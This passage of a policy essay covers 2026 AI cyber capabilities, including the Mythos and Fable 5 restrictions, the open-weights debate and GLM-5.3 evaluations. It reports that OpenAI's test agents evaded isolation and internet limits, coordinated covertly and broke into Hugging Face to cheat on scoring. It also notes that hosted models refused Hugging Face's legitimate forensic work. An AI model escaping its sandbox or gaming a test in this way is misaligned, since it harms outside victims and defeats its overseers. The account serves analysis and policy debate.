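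Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this period an adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues against trying to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation indefinitely. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A government trying to keep everyone from reaching that level would have to monitor ever smaller groups and ever cheaper computers. Toner thinks this would be oppressive and ineffective, and she would rather use the delay to make society better able to withstand misuse.

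Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and that such control also blocks good uses. They urged governments to reduce the harm that follows from a given ability as well as trying to limit the ability's spread. Much of the work of reducing harm doesn't need access to the new model. For example, a hospital can back up its data and update its software without using Mythos Preview.

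Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying when a capability becomes widely available, for example through later open releases, or by recognising the danger earlier through better forecasts and tests. Anthropic did some of both with Glasswing by showing what the model could do while keeping the weights. But a developer that withholds its own weights cannot control when a rival publishes an equivalent.

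AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applies the same reasoning to cyberattacks. It describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and puts it at four to seven months for models released in the first half of 2026. AISI cautions that this does not predict how soon an open model will match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. Defenders could therefore have more time than the earlier gaps suggest, but they would be unwise to plan on it.

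### What must go right before it closes

A warning protects users only once they have installed the patches. Suppose defenders need 30 days to find a flaw, 30 to check and report it, 14 to write a patch, and 60 for most users to install it. The total is 134 days, which fits within a seven-month window but not a four-month one. If an overworked volunteer needs 90 days to write the patch, the total rises to 210 days, which leaves almost no margin even with seven months.

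The 14 days is Anthropic's figure for the average time to patch serious flaws found by Mythos Preview. The other durations are invented. The average probably makes repair look faster than it is, because it can include only patched flaws. Anthropic also notes that a patch on its dashboard may not have reached many users.

Releasing a patch can increase the danger for people who don't install it, because it can reveal the flaw to attackers. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can turn known flaws into exploits while many computers remain unpatched. Finding vulnerabilities faster therefore helps most where updates are automatic, and less with hospital equipment or industrial machines, whose owners may have to test every change before installing it.

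Maintainers of small projects also need access to the model, or at least help with what it finds. Much of the world's software depends on projects with few staff, so a company can secure all of its own code and still be exposed through a free component. Anthropic let open-source maintainers apply for access and paid outside firms to check many of its reports. This was useful, but volunteers who receive more reports have no more time to write patches.

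Finally, people without access have to believe the warning, because a company that waits for an attack before believing it loses the benefit of the window. The public had to take the danger of GPT-2 largely on trust, and anyone who remembered that had a reason to be sceptical in 2026. But Anthropic could now point to old flaws in real software, which other people could confirm and patch. Tests by AISI, which was not selling the model, further supported the warning.

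### The case against Anthropic's approach

Outsiders still cannot verify most of Anthropic's claims. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the announcement "a fantastic PR move" and criticizes the press for repeating the company's claims uncritically. He denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objects that almost nobody had patched the flaws the model found and that Anthropic asked the public to trust it about the details.

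Anthropic replies that publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. In April, over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, and Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some claims difficult to verify. They therefore published hashes of several reports. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, so if Anthropic later publishes a report, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the text has not changed. A match is good evidence that Anthropic had the report when the hash first appeared, but it does not prove that the flaw is serious or that a cheaper model would have missed it.

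In June, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, checked the public ledger of these reports. His *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found only 27 fixed flaws listed there, although Anthropic had claimed 88 published advisories. Ten findings were past Anthropic's own 90-day disclosure deadline. Some flaws seemed to have been patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people may have found them independently, and attackers could do the same. By November the dashboard listed far more flaws, including one whose absence Garrity had criticised. Outsiders can therefore check a closed model's findings, but only as long as the developer keeps publishing them.

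The second objection is that a private company chose whom to protect. Large American companies dominated the launch list, and three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Anthropic's models. A bank outside Glasswing could reasonably ask why JPMorganChase got a head start. Anthropic can answer that the partners' software is so widely used that fixing it protects billions of people. That is a strong argument for including Apple or Microsoft, but a weaker one for including a bank, whose fixes mostly protect its own customers.

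Publishing the weights would have removed this favouritism, but it would also have given attackers access. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run the project, which would be fairer if that body could also decide who gets access. On 6 October Anthropic opened a larger programme with three levels of access for security professionals, so more people can now apply, though applications still go to Anthropic.

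An announcement can also encourage rivals to risk more money on a task by showing that it is possible. Anthropic cannot withdraw that knowledge the way it can withdraw a partner's access to the model. But rivals were already close. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another closed model from April, was two to three months ahead of the trend on Epoch's measure. Defenders probably learned more from the warning than rival developers did, though nobody can measure this.

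Restricting access is also good marketing, because a model too dangerous to sell sounds more impressive than one anybody can buy. Anthropic also planned to charge partners for Mythos Preview after their credits ran out. Its commercial interest is a reason to discount its own account, but doesn't explain AISI's results. Willison (2026), an independent developer, defends the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Epoch also concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype.

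Some security researchers would answer that restricting the model hurts defenders too. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* quotes an anonymous researcher who uses the most advanced models to learn what attackers will soon be able to do, and who worries that restrictions will leave defenders less able to anticipate it. Withholding the model did put most defenders outside Glasswing at this disadvantage for two months, which is a good argument for wider access through a hosted service.

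Glasswing supports the argument from learning in one respect, since many companies began to look for flaws only after a striking demonstration. But they did so without the model's weights. Repairs were slow mainly because too few people were available to check reports and write patches, and publishing the model would not have supplied more.

### Fable 5 and the 18-day recall

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of models like Mythos Preview. On 9 June, 18 days later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, along with a related but more restricted model, Mythos 5. Either Anthropic's safeguards had improved very quickly or they had been close to ready in May, and outsiders had little time to find out which.

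On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm in Washington, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government, an order limiting who may receive or use a technology. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) adds that it applied to citizens of allied countries.

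CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the Commerce Department required only a partial recall. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality and the order took effect at once, so the company switched off both models for all customers. Fortune was reporting the shutdown by 12:25 the next morning, about seven hours after the order arrived.

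The reason for the order is harder to establish because the government never published the text, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says the concern was security tasks such as identifying software vulnerabilities. The firm also reports that a US official confirmed the order's existence, and that Anthropic called the problem narrow and had received no detailed written case for the restriction. The public had to trust the government's account of the danger, much as it had earlier had to trust Anthropic's.

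Anthropic called the order disproportionate and argued that other models, including GPT-5.5, already had the ability in question. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* notes that this resembles the case for open weights, whose defenders also say that restrictions mostly take capabilities away from people who obey the rules. Anthropic's position is still consistent, because it wanted to sell access to a model it could monitor and withdraw. Its claim about marginal risk may well have been right, but outsiders could not test it without the government's evidence.

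The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. It had authorised a partial return of Mythos 5 a few days earlier, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July.

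The episode shows that a company can recall a closed model worldwide in an evening. None of the attempts to withdraw GPT-4chan, LLaMA or Stable Diffusion 1.5 came close. But the recall could not erase any exploits users had obtained in the first three days. It also came from a government whose reasons were secret. The power to recall a model is valuable, but whoever holds it can also use it on weak evidence.

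Much of the burden of preventing misuse fell on customers who had broken no rule. They lost a model they had just started to use, although older ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 remained available. About 100 security leaders, including former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, signed a letter asking the government to reverse the ban because it had taken the best models away from defenders. Fable 5 was also less useful when it returned. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, reports that Anthropic said it would send some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8.

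A recall also gives customers a reason to prefer open-weight models, which nobody can recall. On 13 June, the day after the shutdown, Z.ai launched the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and cited the ban as evidence that customers could not rely on American models. Z.ai's shares rose 33%.

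## The Hugging Face breach and the July 2026 letter on open weights

AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face. The closed models that Hugging Face first tried for its investigation refused much of the work, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai had launched a month earlier. The case is the strongest recent evidence that defenders benefit from open weights. Days after OpenAI admitted its part, a group of technology companies published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that access to them might help attackers more than defenders.

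### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could attack software. The models ran as agents, which means they could act on a computer, for example by running programs, as well as write text. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face and part of OpenAI's own research network. Most of them ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to know what the models could do.

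The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents looked elsewhere for answers and information about the scoring. Most had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but their recorded reasoning shows they expected the scoring program to reject it. OpenAI's version of the program would not have rejected it, and the attack did not improve their scores.

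OpenAI also invited two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on their six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The reason they gave most often was to learn how the scoring worked. The investigators took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, and nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how far the break-in went.

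Keeping the weights private did not prevent the breach, because the developer itself was running the model. OpenAI could in principle see everything the agents did. One of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related failure in July did not know how serious it was. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. Its control over the model helped only after that, when it stopped the tests and locked away the experimental model's weights, which nobody could have done with a published model.

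Hugging Face had no say in the test but bore much of its consequences. Its staff worked around the clock, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials, and the company advised users to replace theirs. The agents had reached a limited set of internal data, and some copied private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI was able to stop the agents, but doing so could not undo that exposure.

### What GLM-5.2 did for the investigation

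Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intrusion was first detected by the company's system for sorting security alerts, which is built around language models. Investigators then used GLM-5.2 to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. It helped them reconstruct the order of events, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. Most of the recorded actions had failed, and a person reading the log from the beginning would have spent most of their time on them. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days.

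The investigators had tried hosted models first. To analyse an attack, they had to show the model large numbers of real attack commands, and the hosted models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Running GLM-5.2 on its own machines also let Hugging Face keep the credentials in the log inside the company.

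Accounts differ on how much GLM-5.2 mattered. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) also credits it with helping to detect the breach, which goes further than Hugging Face's disclosure. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, told CNBC that it contained the attack "very quickly using this model", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. But containing the attack also meant closing flaws, rebuilding machines and revoking credentials, and GLM-5.2 probably helped mainly by showing staff where to act. Hugging Face estimates that the model saved several days, but nobody has repeated the investigation without it. The estimate is still plausible, and the time matters because an intruder can keep using a stolen credential until the defenders know it is stolen.

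The case is good evidence that defenders may need a capable model they control. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes chief executive Clément Delangue as saying that open models let the company work "without asking anyone's permission". Delangue's business depends on open models, so he has a reason to emphasise this. In its more measured disclosure, the company advised other organisations to have a suitable model ready before an attack, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

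Defenders can also get some of this control without open release. The developer of a closed model could approve defenders before an emergency and relax the safeguards for them, much as Anthropic now does with its levels of access for security professionals. That would deal with the refusals, though defenders would still have to send their logs to another company. A developer could also supply the weights under contract to organisations such as hospitals and banks, but the leak of LLaMA shows the risk of giving copies to many recipients. Hugging Face needed no such arrangement in July because it could download an open-weight model and start work.

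The investigation does not show that broad access helps defenders more than attackers overall. It is one case, and few victims know as much about running AI models as Hugging Face does. One commenter on the disclosure asked whether a company without an expensive server could do the same. Another replied that four small machines would be enough, but a victim would also need staff who could set them up. Attackers could download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face could, and they don't publish reports on how it helped them. The intruders in this case ran on closed models, so the incident is also weak evidence of what attackers do with open ones.

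### Kimi K3 and the fear of a ban

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its model Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced the breach, and published the model's weights on 27 July. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on standard tests at a much lower price. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that US officials might restrict such models.

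On 22 July, more than 200 start-ups objected to a ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and 22 other organisations published their own letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counts 235 signatories by early August and considers their worry about restrictions reasonable after what happened to Fable 5. The letter does not mention China or the Hugging Face breach.

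### The letter's argument

The text of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes roughly the following argument.

1. In the 1980s most people in the industry thought that companies had to keep tight control of their code. Open-source software now supports most of the internet, and AI presents a similar choice.
2. Open weights let organisations use advanced AI without training a model themselves or paying the highest prices for every task.
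3. They increase competition, which lowers prices and spreads the gains.
4. They let customers control their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier.
5. They also carry "real and distinct risks". The developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and altered versions are difficult to trace or reverse.
6. But attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.
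7. Closed models are not inherently safe either. They can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.
8. If many people can examine a model, they will find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.
9. Governments should therefore avoid premature restrictions on open models, and tie protections to demonstrated harms.

The economic steps are the easiest to support. For example, the European bank Revolut says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. Step 7 also has good support, because OpenAI's closed model had failed badly that month and the victim announced the attack before the developer knew it was responsible.

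The conclusion fits poorly with the fifth step. The signatories accept that a developer cannot control weights after release, which is the main factual premise of the argument from irreversibility. They then ask governments to base protections on demonstrated harms, in line with the argument from learning. But nobody could withdraw the model that caused the harm, so this approach is reasonable only if the first demonstrated harm is likely to be small.

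Step 8 relies on the comparison with open-source software. Huxiu's *微软等25家机构联名公开信支持开放权重AI模型* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the letter, rejects the comparison because weights are not readable like code, and concludes that the signatories have shown only that outsiders can test an open model. Testing is still valuable, and outsiders have found many weaknesses that way. Mazin Gilbert, who runs a foundation within the Linux Foundation, which signed the letter, told an audience in Lisbon that people can fix flaws in open models because everyone can see them. But attackers can keep the uncorrected copies. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards in open weights are "effectively meaningless".

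### Amodei's reply

On 27 July Anthropic published Amodei's response. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not prevent an attack, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

His main worry was that an authoritarian government might build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for war or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether that government publishes the weights, since the most worrying model might be one it keeps for its own army. His second worry was that models might be misused for cyberattacks and biological attacks, or pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thought open weights might be riskier in these cases because their safeguards can be removed, their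 use is hard to monitor, and they can't be recalled once released.

Amodei proposed stricter controls on selling advanced chips to China, a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training one model on another's output), and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He would exempt weaker models, such as those from universities and start-ups. He acknowledged that the testing would have to be global to be effective, but thought China might agree because it too has reason to fear biological weapons.

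He disagreed with the letter on two points. He doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, he said a sufficiently capable model might let someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID vaccines.

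The example is frightening but partly hypothetical. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices did not settle how much the models of that time helped, and newer models are stronger. Amodei reasonably presents the danger as a possibility that tests should investigate. The body of his reply does not address the opposite problem, that his company's safeguards had just obstructed the victim of an attack.

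### Where the letter and the reply disagree

| Issue | The letter of 24 July | Amodei's reply of 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Economic benefits | Wider access, more competition, more control for customers | Agrees, but says "at least for some use cases" about competition |
| Control after release | The developer loses it | Agrees |
| A ban on open weights | Opposes it | Opposes it |
| Distillation | A legitimate technique; narrow rules should cover unlawful copying | Narrow rules, with a crackdown on large-scale copying |
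| Safety tests | Favours testing by a broad community | Would make tests mandatory for all sufficiently capable models |
| Developing safeguards | Easier with open weights | At least as likely to be harder |
| Attack and defence | Access strengthens defence | At least as likely to favour attackers |

The disagreement is narrower than the public argument suggested, but still important. Amodei does not say what would happen if a model failed a mandatory test. If the developer could not publish the weights, the rule would ban some open-weight models, though not the whole category. The signatories might well call that a premature restriction. It is also unclear whether open models would have to meet stricter limits than closed ones, as Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend.

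### What evidence would decide

Whether access favours attack or defence depends on how many more attacks people attempt and how many more of them defenders stop. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and 20% succeed, and a new open-weight model then raises the number of attempts to 1,500. If defenders use the same model to reduce the success rate to 15%, successful attacks still rise from 200 to 225. The rate would have to fall below about 13.3% for the release to reduce the total. Hugging Face's experience suggests that a model can speed up an investigation, but it doesn't show how large either effect is.

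A record of which models attackers use would be the obvious evidence, but it is hard to get. Even with the log of more than 17,000 actions, Hugging Face could not tell which model had attacked it, or whether that model was open or closed, until OpenAI came forward. Investigators could also compare how many similar organisations suffer break-ins, and how quickly they recover, before and after the release of a strong open-weight model. The comparison would be rough, because closed models and ordinary security tools improve at the same time. OpenAI expects open models to match its agents' abilities soon, so this comparison may be possible before long.

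The answer may also differ between fields. In computer security, defenders can sometimes repair a flaw and distribute the patch within days, though repairs often take much longer, as they did after Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview. A vaccine takes months at best to develop and distribute. Waiting to count real attacks would be unacceptable in biology, so the useful evidence would come from hostile testing like OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, laboratory trials with trained people, and realistic estimates of how fast a country could respond.

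Even if open access favours defenders in computer security, a general-purpose model may have both security and biological abilities, and its developer cannot publish the first without the second unless it separates them during training. Developers can try to do this by filtering biological material out of the training data, and Amodei mentions research on training models in separable parts as another promising approach. Progress on these methods would make it easier to release a model like GLM-5.2 to defenders without also increasing the biological risk.

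### Who gains from open weights

Nearly everyone in this debate had money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubts that principle explains much of the opposition to a ban. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and it may need new customers as OpenAI and Anthropic try to reduce their dependence on it. Replit builds its products on other companies' models, so it gains from cheaper ones. Hugging Face, another signatory, hosts open models.

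OpenAI's position is harder to explain this way, because it sells mostly closed models. On 22 July Axios published *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), yet OpenAI signed the letter within days, as did Google. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. OpenAI had worked closely with officials before it could release GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Signing also required little of OpenAI, since the letter does not oblige anyone to publish weights.

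Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, also sells closed models and was preparing to go public. The Next Web points out that Anthropic also had a direct commercial grievance, because the White House accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot denies this, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have made much difference. Just Security endorses Amodei's call for testing but treats his position on distillation as an indirect way of eliminating Anthropic's main open-weight competitors.

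David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, more broadly accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government to remove their open-source competition. An anonymous source told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies had proposed a ban on open models to the administration every three to five months. The source named no company, so the claim does not contradict Amodei's denial. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, Amodei acknowledges that a ban would shield companies like his from competition but insists that this was never his goal.

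Mandatory testing could still protect established companies from competition if it is expensive. Amodei's exemption would help small developers, but not a new one whose model was good enough to compete with Anthropic's best. An independent tester with published standards would reduce this risk, and public funding could cover the cost for developers who give their models away. The risk is a reason to design the tests carefully rather than reject them, because a company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer. Open weights may likewise help defenders even though they also help Nvidia sell chips.

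The companies' campaign seems to have worked. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the administration changed course after the outcry and turned to making American models more competitive. The 235 signatories could make themselves heard within days, but hospital patients have no comparable way to lobby. They have just as much at stake if their hospital is attacked, whether the attacker uses an open model or the hospital lacks one for its defence.

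## Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 and the spread of cyberattack capability

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that Hugging Face had used to investigate its breach. Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks because GLM-5.3 was unusually good at finding and attacking flaws in software. On one of Anthropic's tests, it later wrote working attacks almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general sale in April. Defenders had from April until Z.ai released the weights to prepare for an open-weight model with this ability.

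### Two weeks between announcement and release

Z.ai wanted the two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Other customers could still use the model for ordinary work. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai offered it through its coding products from the first day. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* says that Z.ai reserved the most sensitive security functions for partners and verified users.

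Z.ai justified publishing the weights by arguing that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield". Attackers can already read open-source code, so its maintainers need a tool that is just as easy to get. A small team could run GLM-5.3 without asking a closed developer for access, which was an advantage two months after a US order had cut everyone off from Anthropic's newest models. Z.ai also offered to scan maintainers' code. It acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the weights once they were public.

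Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and SemiAnalysis quotes its promise of "no regional limits". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai chose the same licence for a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, but had not announced a licence for the full model when it launched. Licence terms matter to companies that want to build products on the model, but criminals can ignore them.

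Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3 by only two weeks, even though it had already measured the model's skill at attacking software. In 2019, OpenAI had taken nine months to release the full GPT-2, with little evidence that it was dangerous, and had used the time to see what people did with smaller versions. Z.ai announced the length of its delay before it had finished testing, which gave outsiders the sort of fixed date that Hugh Zhang had wanted from OpenAI. But tests can affect a release only if the developer is willing to miss the date, and two weeks left little time for anyone else to check the results.

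The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 34 days after the model was announced and nearly three weeks after its weights became public. CAISI and the UK's AISI had been quicker with Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, although Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a selection of tests. If Z.ai had waited five weeks after the announcement to release GLM-5.3's weights, it could have seen CAISI's findings first, but as a Chinese company it had no obligation to act on them.

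Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak and that other developers published versions with weakened safeguards within days of the launch. The two weeks were therefore more useful for warning defenders than for making the published model safer.

### A stronger model from weights already public

According to *GLM-5.3*, the model's page on Hugging Face, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from further training. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, 59 days before it announced GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. Z.ai trained the new model to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, but says the model's security skills grew faster than it expected.

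CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was accurate about GLM-5.2 as published, but within weeks Z.ai had more than doubled the model's ability to write exploits through further training. OpenAI had tried to anticipate this kind of training when it tested gpt-oss. To repeat Z.ai's work, another group would have needed its training methods and plenty of computing power, which was unrealistic for a lone criminal but might have been possible for a government. Withholding GLM-5.3 could not remove that possibility because GLM-5.2 was already public.

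CAISI also notes that Z.ai published no results of its own on cyberattack ability when it released GLM-5.2. In August, Z.ai improved on this by publishing such results before it released the weights, so people could learn of the danger without having the model.

### What the evaluations found

Z.ai, Anthropic and the security research firm Irregular each tested GLM-5.3 on different tasks and compared it with different closed models. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's figures when it announced them. Anthropic's figures come from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study published a month after the release.

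| Tester and task | GLM-5.3 | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai: confirm flaws in source code (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Fable 5: 83.8%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 83.6% |
| Z.ai: turn known browser flaws into exploits, with credit for partial success (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | Fable 5: 78.0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 76.5% |
| Z.ai: write exploits within a six-hour budget (ExploitGym, 869 tasks) | 130 | Fable 5: 247; GPT-5.6 Sol: 293 |
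| Anthropic: write complete exploits on ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic: take full control of a program | 4% of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| Irregular: carry out a multi-stage attack at least once | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10; Gemini 4 Argon: 12 of 12 |

ExploitBench gives a model known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and measures how far it gets towards running its own commands. Irregular built simulated networks based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route, complete interdependent steps and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 moving from one compromised application to internal services and then coordinating several machines. This was the best result Irregular had recorded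 for an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* warns that Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 and Astra were not identical. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, which reports Argon's result, gives the same warning.

### Why some tests show near parity and others a gap

Much of the difference comes from which models GLM-5.3 was compared with. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April, while Z.ai and Irregular used newer models. In July, CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, close to the 54.4% that Z.ai reports for GLM-5.3 and well below Fable 5's 78.0%. Z.ai and CAISI ran the test differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, the scores are consistent with GLM-5.3 nearly matching Anthropic's April model after Anthropic had developed a stronger one.

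The apparent parity in finding flaws is less informative because CyberGym hardly separates the models in Z.ai's comparison. All of them, including GLM-5.2, scored between 77% and 85%. Such scores may also depend partly on memorization. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code, code memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Irregular saw the same pattern in closed models, so memorization might not change the ranking, but it could make all the models look better at finding unfamiliar flaws than they are.

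Small differences in reliability per step also matter more in long attacks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete an attack of 20 independent steps in 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of attempts. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete only 36%. Two models with almost equal results on single tasks can therefore have very different success rates when attacking a whole network.

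The gap between Anthropic's two exploit rates, 12.2% and 13.7%, could easily be random, since each rate comes from 410 attempts and the models attacked the same 41 flaws repeatedly. Both rates measure success per attempt. An attacker with a private copy of a model can retry as often as their budget allows, so the share of flaws they could exploit may be higher. Anthropic reports elsewhere that Mythos Preview produced a complete exploit for 21 of the 41 flaws in at least one version of the test.

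Anthropic has a commercial reason to draw attention to the dangers of a cheaper competitor, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* mentions Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. But the broad finding doesn't depend on Anthropic. CAISI, which sells no models, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute put the model's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's.

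In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took a more relaxed view than OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had warned that open-weight models near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The article said early tests of other open models suggested the alarm might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had completed none of ExploitBench's 41 exploits, while the best closed models averaged 20. This was fair evidence about Kimi K3, but within a few weeks Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 showed that it was a poor guide to open models in general.

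Two other open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero on Anthropic's test of taking control of a program. Attackers who wanted this ability in a model they could run privately therefore had no obvious substitute for GLM-5.3, which weakens any claim that Z.ai's release changed nothing. However, a rival might well have supplied a substitute later.

### How far open models are behind

Evaluators usually express the gap between open and closed models in months, based on when closed models first reached the level of the best open one. AISI gave GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, it only matched a model almost seven months older, so AISI gives the gap as a range.

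| Evaluator | Open-weight models | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Leading models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

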